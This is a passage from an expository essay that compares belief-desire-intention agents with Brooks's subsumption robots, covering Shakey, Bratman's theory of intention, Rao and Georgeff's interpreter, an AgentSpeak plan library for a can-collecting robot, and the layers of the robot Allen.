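# Belief-Desire-Intention Agents and Behavior-Based Robots: Two Models of Purpose

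## Purposive behaviour and the question of where a goal is kept

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents and behavior-based robots are two designs for machines that act for a purpose. Engineers developed both in the 1980s and 1990s, and they disagreed about what such a machine has to contain. A BDI agent is a program that keeps separate records of beliefs, desires and intentions, which are roughly facts about its surroundings, outcomes to bring about, and courses of action to which it is already committed. A behavior-based robot consists of modules that each connect sensing directly to action to produce a whole behaviour, such as avoiding a wall or reaching for an object. The best-known robots of this kind contain no record of what they are for.

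Both designs aim at purposive behaviour, which reliably brings about some outcome and adjusts when circumstances would prevent it. A falling stone reliably reaches the ground, but its behaviour is not purposive because it does not go round a ledge. A person fetching milk who finds the fridge empty goes to the shop, and if the shop is shut she may knock on a neighbour's door. The two camps disagreed about what must exist inside a machine for it to behave in this way.

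### Three things called a goal

The word "goal" can refer to what a designer wanted, to what an observer reads into the behaviour, or to what a state inside the machine stands for. In simple devices the three coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. The manufacturer of a room thermostat, for example, wanted a device that keeps rooms at the chosen temperature. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, a visitor who sees the boiler start when someone opens a window and stop once the room has warmed up will say that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. Inside the device, the position of a dial or a number in memory stands for 20 degrees, and the boiler switches on or off according to the difference between that value and the measured temperature.

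The goal a machine was designed for, the goal an observer attributes to it, and what its mechanism represents can all differ, as a homing torpedo shows. Suppose the torpedo has a microphone on each side and steers towards the louder sound. Its designers wanted to sink enemy ships. An observer who watches it follow a zigzagging ship will say that it is after that ship. The mechanism contains two sound levels and a linkage that turns the rudder until they match, and none of its states represents a ship or the sinking of one. If the ship's crew drops a noisemaker overboard, the torpedo turns towards the noisemaker. The designers' goal has failed and the observer has to revise the description, but the mechanism is working exactly as it did before.

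The person fetching milk had no designer, and observers readily ascribe a goal to her. Most people would also say that she has the goal in mind. She can tell someone what she went out for, drop the errand if she learns from a message that there is milk at home, or resume it after a half-hour conversation. Whether her brain uses a distinct stored state to do this is a question for psychology, but engineers hoped to reproduce these abilities when they gave machines records of their goals.

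An explicit goal, also called a represented goal, is a state inside the agent that stands for an outcome, can be read or changed by other parts, and helps cause the behaviour. In a thermostat with a clock that lowers the set temperature at night, the set temperature is an explicit goal. An implicit goal is an outcome that the agent's parts jointly tend to bring about although no internal state stands for it. Keeping a car's engine near a certain temperature is an example. When the wax in a valve in the cooling system reaches that temperature, it melts, the valve opens, and coolant flows to the radiator. No other part of the car can read or change the wax's melting temperature, so a mechanic who wants the engine to stay near a different temperature has to fit a different valve.

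The causal condition is easy to overlook. A "20 degrees" sticker on the thermostat's casing stands for an outcome, and anyone can read it or write over it, but it has no effect on the boiler. A goal written down somewhere in a machine may likewise have no effect on what the machine does.

An observer's description of an agent cannot settle whether the agent's goal is explicit. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, the best-known critic of stored goals, wrote in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that an observer can legitimately talk about an agent's beliefs and goals even if the agent manipulates no symbolic data structures while it runs. He objected to inferring from such a description that the agent contains corresponding data structures.

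### Feedback, and McFarland's three kinds of system

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an earlier account of purpose in machines, did not mention stored goals. It proposed classifying behaviour by the relation between an object's output and its input, and deliberately left out the object's internal organisation. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

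Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A clock fails this test because its movement has no final condition. A gun fails because, although people use it for a purpose, they can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes. They conceded that the definition was vague and sharpened it with the idea of negative feedback, in which signals from the goal show the remaining error and so correct the behaviour. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by that error. A frog's strike at a fly is therefore purposeful but not teleological, since the strike is too fast for any signal from the fly to alter it once it has begun.

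Feedback can also fail when a machine following a moving light overshoots and then overcorrects, swinging more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. The three authors compared this to what happens when a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, tries to drink a glass of water. The patient's hand swings further as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

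The 1943 account made it respectable to attribute purpose to machines, but it left open where the goal is. In that account, the correcting signals come from the target itself, such as a ship that makes noise or a lamp that shines. A carton of milk in a shop three streets away sends no signal to the person who sets out to buy it. Something else has to guide the early part of her walk, and the account does not supply it because it sets internal structure aside.

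David McFarland, a researcher on animal behaviour, distinguished three kinds of system by what they contain. A goal-achieving system registers the goal state once it has arrived. A doorbell, for example, buzzes when someone presses the button, but it does nothing to bring the visitor to the door. A goal-seeking system moves towards an end state without registering it, as a marble spinning in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. A goal-directed system contains a representation of the goal state that guides its behaviour. McFarland included both thermostats and human planning in this category. A system with an explicit goal is goal-directed in this sense.

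A marble in a bowl counts as goal-seeking simply because it rolls back to the bottom when nudged, but a ridge across the bowl will stop it permanently. The robots of the 1980s had to handle obstacles better than this, whether or not they stored a goal. The torpedo is harder to classify. Rosenblueth and colleagues considered it a model case of purpose because error controls its path. By McFarland's test it seems to be a goal-seeking system, since nothing in it represents the hit. Much of the later argument about robots concerns machines like the torpedo, which have plenty of feedback but no representation of the goal.

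In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, McFarland questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour had any use for his richest categories, goal-directed and intentional behaviour. At the opposite extreme, the philosopher Alan Montefiore argued that no one can explain the meaningful use of language without them.

### Shakey and the sense-model-plan-act cycle

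Both camps were reacting to a style of robot whose most famous example was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a rangefinder on top and "cat-whisker" touch sensors around the edge. A large computer elsewhere in the building did the reasoning and communicated with the robot by radio.

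*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of reports, describes in detail an experiment that the team planned on paper, then carried out and filmed. The operator types an English sentence telling the robot to block a certain door with box 2. A language program converts the sentence into a logical formula, BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2), which is true when box 2 blocks door DPDPCLK from room RCLK. The robot's model of its surroundings is also a set of formulas, initially 170, which give the positions of boxes, the connections between rooms, and the probable error in the robot's own position.

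A planning program called STRIPS then looks for a sequence of actions that would make the goal formula true. For each action, it lists the preconditions, the facts the action makes false and the facts it makes true. To go through a door, for example, the robot must be next to the door, and nothing can be blocking the door. Afterwards, the robot is in the next room and no longer in the first. STRIPS matches these lists against the goal to produce a plan: go to a door, pass through it, go to a second door, pass through that, and push the box into place.

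Another program, PLANEX, carries out the plan. After every action it checks the model again and, from the steps whose conditions now hold, picks the one nearest the goal. It can therefore repeat a step that went wrong or skip one that chance has made unnecessary. To test this, the experimenters put a box that was not in the model in front of the second door. The vision routines detected that the path was blocked, measured the box and added it to the model as BOX3. PLANEX then found that the same general plan would work through a different room, and Shakey took that route.

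The formula BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2) is a clear case of an explicit goal. It represents an outcome, the planner reads it, and if someone had typed a different sentence, a different formula would have replaced it and sent the robot elsewhere.

Brooks called this way of organising a robot sense-model-plan-act. The robot senses its surroundings and builds a model of them. A planner then works out a course of action using only the model, and the robot carries it out. Brooks found the same cycle in two other early robots, the CART at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse, and wrote that they and Shakey ran "excruciatingly slowly" although they used the most powerful computers available. Moravec (1998), who had worked on the CART, wrote in *Shakey the robot* that Shakey took hours to form and execute a plan on a very good day. In the retrospective *Shakey*, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017),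 two of whom helped build the robot, estimate that it probably covered less than a kilometre in its whole life.

Shakey was also brittle because it depended on rooms prepared for it. The team painted the boxes plain red, grey or white so that the camera could find their edges. They had tried black, but it reflected too little light for the rangefinder. They also fitted dark baseboards, chose unmarked floor tiles and allowed very little to move. Brooks noted that the experimenters would sometimes secretly move a block, perhaps once in a run of many hours, and that Shakey never perceived the movement, though it might later register that the scene had changed. The CART failed merely because shadows moved with the sun, which made its estimate of its own position wrong.

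Brooks was arguing for a rival design, but Shakey's builders do not dispute that the robot was slow or that its boxes were painted. Kuipers and colleagues differ from him in emphasis. They regard PLANEX's ability to detect and repair failures as a critical part of the system, and the BOX3 experiment supports this view. Shakey could cope with a change in the world once the change had entered its model, though getting it into the model was the hard part.

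On Brooks's own account, Shakey spent most of its computing time on perception and model-building, and comparatively little on planning and acting. Storing the goal formula took almost none. Someone defending explicit goals could therefore blame the world model for the computing time and keep the goal, but the two are hard to separate in a machine of this kind. A formula that mentions BOX2 is useful only as long as perception keeps the symbol attached to the right box, so a goal in that form requires much of the world model too. The next generation of designers had to work out, among other things, whether an explicit goal could take a form that needed less computation.

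### From Shakey to the mid-1990s

The Shakey project ended in 1972, when the US defence research agency DARPA moved its funding from robotics to knowledge-based systems and speech understanding. The CART and Hilare projects continued to use the same cycle into the early 1980s. According to Brooks, a number of researchers became concerned around 1984 that a robot should operate at the speed of animals and people, with unreliable sensors and in changing surroundings. None of the early systems had been extended to such conditions.

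The two responses developed at almost the same time. Brooks published his layered design for robots in 1986. In 1987 the philosopher Michael Bratman published a theory of intention as commitment to a plan, and the designers of BDI agents drew on it. By 1991 some groups were putting a planner on top of fast reactive modules, but Brooks thought this would only slightly delay the point at which the reasoning system reached its limits. Nils Nilsson, one of Shakey's builders, moved partway towards the reactive approach. In 1994 he published a kind of control program that runs an action only while its condition is the first true one on a list. A year later Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described the basic loop of a BDI interpreter for a general audience of agent researchers. By then both designs had been used in working systems.

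### A robot that collects cans

The two designs are easier to compare on a single task. A robot has to find empty drink cans in a set of offices and bring them to a bin. The offices are in use, and no one has adapted them for the robot. A can the robot has seen may be gone when it arrives, or a door that was open may be shut. Someone may also ask the robot, halfway through the task, to stay out of one office until a meeting is over.

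Connell (1989) built a robot for this kind of task at MIT and ran it in an unmodified office among moving people. According to the abstract of his report, the robot's "only goal is to collect and return empty soda cans", and it is controlled by more than 40 independent behaviours spread over 24 loosely connected processors. The quoted phrase gives the designer's goal, and anyone watching the robot would probably describe it in the same words. This does not establish whether anything in those processors represented a can in its proper place. A BDI program for the same job would store such a representation from the start, and a user could in principle inspect it.

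The dispute leaves two questions open. The first is whether purposive behaviour requires explicit goals at all, or only for some tasks. A robot asked to leave one office alone until later is more likely to need an explicit goal than one avoiding a chair. The second is which model fits language-model agents, which carry out tasks by running a language model in a loop with tools, memory and instructions. The text such an agent receives usually states its task in plain words. A person or a program can easily read and change those words, but that does not yet show that they guide the agent's behaviour any more than a sticker on a thermostat guides the thermostat.

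## Belief-desire-intention agents: the case for explicit goals

The BDI design began as a theory about people. Most philosophers had held that an intention is only some combination of beliefs and desires. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treated intentions as distinct from both, as elements of the partial plans that organise a person's activities over time. His example, reproduced in lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), is playing basketball in the afternoon. His desire to play has to compete with his other desires, but once he intends to play, "the matter is settled", and he normally stops weighing the pros and cons.

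### Why an agent with little time should settle on plans

Bratman then worked with two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, on a design for artificial agents. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that thinking takes time. Decision theory describes an agent that compares all its possible actions and takes the one with the best expected result. The longer a real agent spends on this comparison, the more likely the world is to change and undermine the assumptions behind it. Planning programs had a related weakness, because even those that could replan after a failure relied on the world not changing while they did so.

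Bratman and colleagues' remedy is to let existing plans limit further thought. Someone who plans to attend a meeting this afternoon has the definite problem of how to get there. She can ignore options that would make her miss it, and she can take her attendance for granted when she plans the rest of the day. Her plans can also be sketchy. She can decide to buy a book without deciding how to pay for it. Spending all her cash at lunch would conflict with a plan to pay cash, but not with the sketchier plan, because she can still use a card.

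In their design, one component proposes ways to fill the gaps in existing plans, and another proposes options when the surroundings change. A compatibility filter discards options that conflict with what the agent already plans to do, and a deliberation process weighs the rest. The filter saves time only if it is much faster than deliberation, so it can be approximate and will sometimes let a conflicting option through or block a compatible one. A filter override specifies when a conflicting option goes to deliberation anyway.

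An imaginary repair robot called Rosie shows how hard it is to set the override well. Rosie goes to mend a video display and brings a replacement picture tube. If the only fault is that someone has turned the contrast down, Rosie should reconsider the plan, since turning a knob is far easier than fitting a tube. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, Rosie may spend so long comparing repair with replacement that the slightly better choice doesn't make up for the delay. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in such cases and bold when it carries on with its plan.

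No override mechanism could limit deliberation to the cases where it would be worthwhile. An agent that had one would in effect already know the answer, and could just adopt the new option without deliberating. The designer therefore has to choose a level of caution that suits the costs. For example, it makes sense to reconsider often if tubes are expensive. Researchers later measured how agents with different levels of caution perform in a simulated grid called Tileworld.

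The 1988 paper specified a design and listed several procedures that still had to be invented, including one for monitoring old plans as beliefs change. Its argument also applies only to agents that deliberate. It recommends storing plans because they reduce deliberation, which is no reason to store them in a robot that never compares courses of action.

### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

If an agent is to hold on to its goals, a designer needs to know when it may let go of them. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), answered this in formal logic. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition, which reads as follows with the original operator GOAL in place of their CHOOSE:

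(P-GOAL x φ) ≡ (GOAL x (LATER φ)) ∧ (BEL x ¬φ) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x φ) ∨ (BEL x □¬φ)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER φ))]

Here x is the agent and φ is the outcome. BEL means "believes". LATER φ means that φ is false now but will be true at some time, and □¬φ means that φ will never be true. BEFORE p q means that if q ever comes true, p comes true first.

An agent has a persistent goal that φ when it has the goal that φ should come about later, believes that φ is not yet true, and will not give up the goal until it believes either that φ is true or that φ never will be. Suppose a can-collecting robot has the persistent goal that a certain can be in the bin. It may give up that goal once it believes the can is there or never will be, but not merely because its battery is low or there is a more attractive can elsewhere.

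Cohen and Levesque define intending an action as having a persistent goal to have done the action immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes actions done by accident.

Creel and colleagues describe and try to repair faults that the logician Munindar Singh found in this theory in 1992. Under the theory's definition of intention, no agent can intend the same action twice in a row. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the outcome is not yet true, but after acting once, the agent believes the action has been done. A lumberjack could therefore intend the first stroke of the axe but not the second. Creel and colleagues tie each action to an expected result, so the lumberjack can intend the second stroke to make a deeper cut than the first.

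Singh also showed that, under certain assumptions of the theory, an agent's persistent goal must come true even if the agent does nothing about it. Creel and colleagues respond by adding the assumption that agents do not put things off forever. This gap is the more serious one for an engineer, because a robot could meet all three conditions for a persistent goal while standing still, so something has to connect the goal to action.

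### From six features of the environment to three records

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, worked on both the logic and the programs. Cohen and Levesque had defined intention in terms of beliefs and goals. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treated all three as equally basic. They also wanted to keep intentions separate from foreseen side effects. In their logic, an agent that believes a filling always hurts can intend to have a tooth filled without intending the pain.

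Four years later, Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents*, argued that certain environments make all three attitudes necessary. Their example is a system that calculates arrival times for aircraft, puts the aircraft in order and directs the pilots. They list six features of this kind of work:

1. The environment can develop in many ways. The wind, for instance, may change unpredictably.
2. The system can do many things, such as ask an aircraft to change speed, lengthen its path or hold.
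3. The system may have many objectives at once, and they may conflict. It may have to land one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while using the runway as fully as possible.
4. Which action is best depends on the state of the environment and not on the internal state of the system.
5. The system can sense only part of the environment at a time. It receives wind readings from some aircraft at some places.
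6. The environment changes at a pace comparable to that of the system's own computing and acting, so the wind may shift while the system is still working out a landing order.

The system needs beliefs because the best action depends on the environment, and no single sensor reading covers all of it. It therefore has to store what it has learned and keep that information up to date. It also needs information about its objectives and their priorities, which Rao and Georgeff call its desires.

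The argument for intentions depends on the sixth feature. Under decision theory, the system would choose again after every change, which it may not have time to do. A conventional program would finish whatever it had started, no matter how much the situation had changed. Rao and Georgeff want the system to keep its chosen course and reconsider only when something significant happens. To do that, it has to store the course as an intention.

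This compromise depends on the explicit assumption that the system can recognise a potentially significant change instantly. That may be nearly true for an air traffic system with radar data, but it was not true for Shakey, which struggled to get changes into its model.

Rao and Georgeff concede that desires, unlike beliefs, need not be stored, since a system might generate its objectives "instantaneously or functionally". For example, a can-collecting robot could score every can it knows about by distance and recompute the scores at each moment, without storing its earlier desires.

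The concession considerably weakens the case for explicit goals. If desires can come from a formula, the six features show only that an agent must store two records, one of its surroundings and one of its current course of action. The course of action could be stored as a list of movements with no representation of their outcome, which would not be an explicit goal.

Georgeff later took a firmer position in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel discussion he published with Pell and colleagues. He called goals an essential part of the system's state, because a conventional subroutine keeps no record of why it is running. A traveller who misses a train can recover because she remembers where she wants to go, but a program that contains only the steps "walk to platform 4, board the 9:15" has no destination it can use to work out an alternative. This is a better argument for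 explicit goals than the one from the six features, but it covers only failures that call for a different way to reach the same outcome.

### The interpreter, its plans and its commitments

A BDI program runs on an interpreter, a general-purpose loop that consults the records and decides what to do next. In Rao and Georgeff's version, the interpreter first sets up the agent's initial state and then repeats the following steps:

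1. Read the queue of events and list the options that they open up.
2. Deliberate, which means select some of these options.
3. Add the selected options to the record of intentions.
4. If some intention calls for a basic action now, carry it out.
5. Add to the queue any outside events that have happened in the meantime.
6. Remove desires and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Remove desires that have become impossible and intentions that the agent can no longer carry out.

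The last step corresponds to the escape clause in Cohen and Levesque's definition. The fourth step fills the gap Singh found, because on every pass through the loop the agent looks for a way to act on its intentions.

This loop cannot run as written, because it requires the agent to believe everything that follows logically from its beliefs, and no program can compute that in general. Rao and Georgeff therefore describe a simplified version of the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Amy Lansky had introduced in the mid-1980s, and of its successor, dMARS. In this version, beliefs are plain facts about the present, such as "the door of room 12 is open", and cannot contain "or" or "if".

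The agent has a plan library, a stock of ready-made procedures for getting things done. Each plan has three parts. The invocation condition is the event that calls for the plan, such as the arrival of a new goal. The precondition is what must be true for the agent to use the plan. The body is a series of basic actions and subgoals.

An intention is a stack of plans, like the stack of unfinished subroutines in an ordinary program. When a plan reaches a subgoal, the interpreter finds a plan for that subgoal and puts it on top. When the top plan finishes, the interpreter removes it and resumes the one below. An agent can have several intentions at once, and it can suspend one until some condition holds while it works on another.

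Rao and Georgeff describe three commitment strategies, or rules for when an agent may drop an intention. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments, so a blindly committed can-collecting robot would keep heading for a can even after its camera showed an empty desk. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops intentions accordingly, as Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal allows. An open-minded agent also drops an intention when its desires change, for instance after the office manager announces that cans now go in the ordinary rubbish. Rao and Georgeff do not recommend one strategy for all purposes and leave the choice to the user.

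### The can-collecting robot as a plan library

AgentSpeak, a language that Rao published in 1996, is a compact way of writing such plans. Each plan has the form "event : condition <- body". A plus sign marks something new, an exclamation mark marks a goal, and "-!" marks the failure of a goal. Words that begin with a capital letter are placeholders, so C can be any can, R any room and P any place. A small library for the robot might look like this, in the style of Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak:

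```
notice:  +can(C,R)   : true
             <- !binned(C).
done:    +!binned(C) : binned(C)
             <- true.
wait:    +!binned(C) : can(C,R) & off_limits(R)
             <- wait_until_allowed(R); !binned(C).
fetch:   +!binned(C) : can(C,R) & not off_limits(R)
             <- !at(R); grasp(C); !at(bin); release(C); +binned(C).
stay:    +!at(P)     : at(P)
             <- true.
drive:   +!at(P)     : not at(P)
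             <- drive_to(P).
retry:   -!binned(C) : can(C,R)
             <- !binned(C).
gone:    -!binned(C) : not can(C,R)
             <- look_around.
```

Suppose that the robot is in the corridor and sees a can, can7, through the open door of room 12. If nothing goes wrong, the run looks like this:

| Event that calls up a plan | Change in beliefs | Intention stack, top plan first | Next step |
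|---|---|---|---|
| New belief can(can7,room12) | can(can7,room12) added | notice | Post the goal binned(can7) |
| New goal binned(can7) | None | fetch, notice | Post the goal at(room12) |
| New goal at(room12) | None | drive, fetch, notice | Drive to room 12 |
| None | at(room12) replaces at(corridor) | fetch, notice | Grasp the can |
| New goal at(bin) | can(can7,room12) removed | drive, fetch, notice | Drive to the bin |
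| None | at(bin) replaces at(room12) | fetch, notice | Release the can |
| None | binned(can7) added | Empty | Wait for an event |

Suppose someone takes the can while the robot is on its way to room 12. The robot cannot see the desk yet, so its beliefs do not change and the stack is still `drive`, `fetch`, `notice`. When the robot arrives, its vision routine finds nothing on the desk and removes `can(can7,room12)` from the beliefs. The `drive` plan has finished, which leaves `fetch` on top with `grasp(can7)` as its next step. No plan in the library responds to the disappearance of a can, so the interpreter carries out that step and the gripper closes without picking anything up.

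The action fails, and the interpreter abandons `fetch` and posts the event -!binned(can7). Both `retry` and `gone` respond to this event, but the robot no longer believes can7 is in any room, so only the condition of `gone` holds. The robot looks around. If it sees another can, the new belief triggers `notice` and starts a new intention. The old stack empties once `gone` and then `notice` have finished. If the can had slipped from the gripper but was still on the desk, `retry` would have applied and the robot would have tried again.

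Rao and Georgeff's loop removes impossible intentions on every pass, but many real agent languages do not, as the useless grasp shows. In *BDI Agent Architectures*, De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan distinguish declarative goals, which describe a state of affairs, from procedural goals, which are commitments to do something. An agent drops a declarative goal when it comes to believe that the state already holds. Changes in belief generally do not make it drop a procedural goal, and Jason's goals are procedural.

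Jason's interpreter, then, uses binned(can7) only as a label to trigger plans. The plan `done` connects the label to the outcome by having the robot do nothing if it already believes the can is in the bin. Without that plan, binned(can7) would be a doubtful case of an explicit goal. Other parts of the program could still read it and it would help cause the behaviour, but nothing would compare it with the state of the world.

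The request to stay out of one office raises a similar difficulty. If it arrives before the robot has chosen a plan, the robot selects `wait`, suspends that intention and can collect other cans until the meeting is over. If it arrives while the robot is driving to room 12, the robot will drive into the meeting, because the interpreter checks a plan's condition only when it selects the plan. The programmer has to add another plan that is triggered by the request and suspends the intention.

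### Who supplies the means

Everything the robot does in this example, including its recovery from the missing can, comes from a plan that a programmer wrote. De Silva and colleagues describe this as normal practice, in which an agent usually decides how to reach a goal by adopting a pre-specified recipe. STRIPS, the planner in Shakey, assembled a new sequence of actions for each goal, whereas a typical BDI agent selects from sequences that people have assembled for it. Georgeff argues that an agent with limited time should store general plans for later use rather than derive each one from first principles.

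This design works badly in situations that the programmer did not foresee. Suppose a shut door stops the robot on its way to the bin with can7 in its gripper. The plan `fetch` fails, and because the robot has no belief about which room the can is in, the interpreter selects `gone`. The robot then searches for the can even though it is holding it. The person fetching milk could think of asking a neighbour, but a BDI agent does so only if its library contains a plan for borrowing milk.

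Georgeff's missed-train argument contrasts agents that remember their goals with conventional programs, in which the programmer must write the recovery from each failure explicitly. The programmer wrote the recovery in the can library too, which limits what the argument shows. The stored goal does allow several plans to be attached to it. `Retry` works whichever step of `fetch` went wrong, provided the robot still has a belief about which room the can is in, and a programmer could later add a second way of getting a can to the bin without changing `fetch`. These are real advantages, but the robot's resourcefulness still comes mostly from the person who wrote the library.

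Learning could in principle enlarge the library. The organisers of the panel Georgeff joined noted a criticism that the basic BDI model is poorly suited to systems that must learn. Pollack replied that she saw nothing in Bratman's theory that would make a BDI agent ill-suited to learning, although the theory does not have to explain how learning works. Milind Tambe, who worked on the rival architecture Soar, observed that it had a mechanism for learning from its own problem-solving and that BDI systems appeared to have none.

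### What the builders reported

The largest application that Rao and Georgeff describe is OASIS, an air traffic management system. It has one agent for each arriving aircraft, along with agents that order the arrivals, model the wind, check trajectories and coordinate the other agents. Up to seventy or eighty agents run at once. In 1995 the system was in trials at Sydney airport, where it received live radar data alongside the existing operation.

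The agent that orders the arrivals is single-minded. Once it has settled on a landing sequence, it keeps to it until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in that order or that the next one cannot meet its assigned time. If the wind shifts but every aircraft can still arrive on time, the agent does not recalculate, although strict decision theory would require it to. There may be many ways for an aircraft to arrive at a given time, but the aircraft agents' plans include only the most fuel-efficient trajectories.

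Rao and Georgeff report on an air combat simulation whose developers had modelled the pilots' reasoning with rules in the programming language FORTRAN. After the developers replaced the rules with BDI plans, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. Rao and Georgeff credit a language that let users write down what they knew in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. They add that new plans seldom require changes to old ones, because the interpreter calls up each plan by its purpose or by the situation.

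The builders reported these results themselves. For OASIS, they give the number of agents but don't compare delays, fuel use or errors with those of the system then in use. The combat figure measures how quickly people could modify the program, not how well the simulated pilots flew. It also compares BDI plans with FORTRAN rules, and any high-level language designed for the job might have produced some of the gain.

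The reports on these applications support the claim that people find belief-desire-intention programs easier to write and change. They do not confirm Bratman's theory itself. As Pollack pointed out in the panel, PRS is a programming environment, and a developer can use it to build agents that ignore Bratman's claim about how intentions should restrict deliberation.

### Goals that people can read

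Rao and Georgeff also concede that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not contain identifiable data structures that correspond to each. An engineer might use the vocabulary to state what an air traffic system should do and then build it in some other way. Rao and Georgeff kept the correspondence because they expected it to help the system communicate with people or other programs, and to make the system easier to build, maintain and verify. On this view, explicit goals are a good engineering choice, but a system can behave purposively without them.

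Later research has examined one of these benefits, communication with people. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 volunteers from academic institutions to consider scenarios in which a kitchen robot does something unexpected. In one, the user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. Participants said how surprised they were and whether they wanted an explanation, then rated the usefulness of six possible explanations from 1 to 5.

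Each additional point of surprise, also on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by 3.3. The most useful explanations, which scored 4.38 on average, gave the key facts behind the robot's choice, for example that it cannot open the dishwasher while holding things. Long accounts of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88, and long accounts of its intentions scored 3.34. Stating only the high-level goal scored 1.59, slightly more than the 1.53 for stating only the action.

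The survey was small, and the participants saw a still picture and read descriptions instead of watching a robot. Even so, the low score for the goal is easy to understand, because the user in the dishwasher scenario has just given the order. She knows what the robot is meant to achieve but not how the odd action relates to it.

A BDI program records this connection. Wang and colleagues wrote algorithms for Jason that flag an action as surprising when the user would not expect it to follow the previous one. The program then goes up the stack of active intentions and collects the conditions that made each plan applicable. In the can-collecting robot, the same method could explain that the robot has passed an open door with a can in plain view because room 12 is off limits and the robot is waiting until it may go in. The goal binned(can7) links the waiting to the can, but would not explain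 the robot's behavior on its own.

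## Subsumption robots: the case against explicit goals

The BDI version of the can-collecting robot has a stack of intentions, and the goal binned(can7) stays on it until the robot has dealt with the can. Brooks set out to build robots that could do such jobs without explicit goals or intentions. His group at MIT started its mobile robot project in January 1985 and had four working robots by November 1987, according to Flynn and Brooks's *MIT Mobile Robots* (1987). The group used the subsumption architecture, in which layers of simple machines run in parallel and higher layers can override lower ones.

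In Shakey, the vision routines, the planner and PLANEX all had to work before the robot could carry out any task. In a subsumption robot, each layer connects sensing to action and produces its own behaviour. Brooks's group got the bottom layer working on the robot before adding another, and did not alter the existing layer's finite state machines when they did so.

### Registers, timers and fixed wires

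In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) calls the basic component an augmented finite state machine. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Brooks added a few registers, each holding one value, and some timers. In some states, the machine waits for an event, such as a message arriving or a timer running out. In others, it tests its registers and moves to one of two states depending on the result, or it computes a value and sends it to a register or an output wire.

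A robot needs very little to wander. A machine can wait for a ten-second timer to run out, compute a random heading, send it down its output wire, restart the timer and go back to waiting.

Each wire runs from one machine to another, and the designer fixes the wiring in advance. The messages are bare numbers, typically eight bits long, according to Brooks's *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991). The number 90 might be a heading on one wire and a distance on another, depending on how the designer built the machines at each end. A new message replaces whatever was in the receiving register. No machine can read another's registers, although a later version of the programming language let machines in the same group share them.

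Other parts of an agent must be able to read or change an explicit goal. In a BDI agent, every plan can consult the same beliefs, whereas in a subsumption robot, a register's content can affect another machine only through a wire the designer has laid. A wire could carry a number that stands for an outcome, so the architecture does not rule out explicit goals, but it provides no common place to keep them.

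Layers override one another through side taps, which are extra wires attached to existing ones. A message on an inhibiting tap blocks the existing wire. A message on a suppressing tap also blocks the wire but is sent on in place of the usual messages, and the receiving machine treats it as if it had come from the usual sender. Each message's effect lasts two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds in most of the robots.

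A higher layer therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control. In earlier versions, one message could hold a wire for a long period that the designer specified, but Brooks considered the continuous stream better. When a layer stops sending messages, it loses control almost at once, and the layer below takes over without any other part having to detect the change. A BDI agent's intention, by contrast, persists until some condition releases it.

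### Allen and the person in the way

Allen, the group's first robot, had sonar range sensors and odometry, which estimates movement from wheel rotation. A separate computer simulated the network of machines. Allen's three layers are usually called avoid, wander and explore.

The avoid layer treats every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance. If object i is at distance dᵢ in the direction of the unit vector uᵢ, the total force can be written as

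F = −k Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

where k is a constant. When the force is strong enough, the robot moves in the direction of F. With only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached and then scurry away. The layer also contains a separate reflex that halts the robot if it is moving forward and something is right in front of it.

The wander layer produces a random heading about every ten seconds. It adds this heading to the repulsive force, and the sum suppresses the avoid layer's own direction. The robot still avoids obstacles because the sum includes the repulsive force. The halt reflex works as before.

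The explore layer uses the sonar to find a distant place and produces a heading towards it. This heading suppresses the random one and goes into the same kind of sum.

Suppose that Allen is crossing a large room towards the east when a person steps in from the left and stands to the north-east of the robot. For the sake of illustration, let the desired heading be a vector of length 1, let k be 1, and measure distances in metres. The signals then have the following effects:

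1. The sonar registers a new echo. If the person is two metres away, the repulsive force is 0.25, and the sum points about 12 degrees to the right of the robot's course.
2. At one metre, the force is as strong as the desired heading, and the sum points 67.5 degrees to the right.
3. At half a metre, the force is 4. The sum now points about 123 degrees to the right, so the robot retreats.
4. If the person steps directly in front of the moving robot, the halt reflex stops it, whatever the explore layer is sending.
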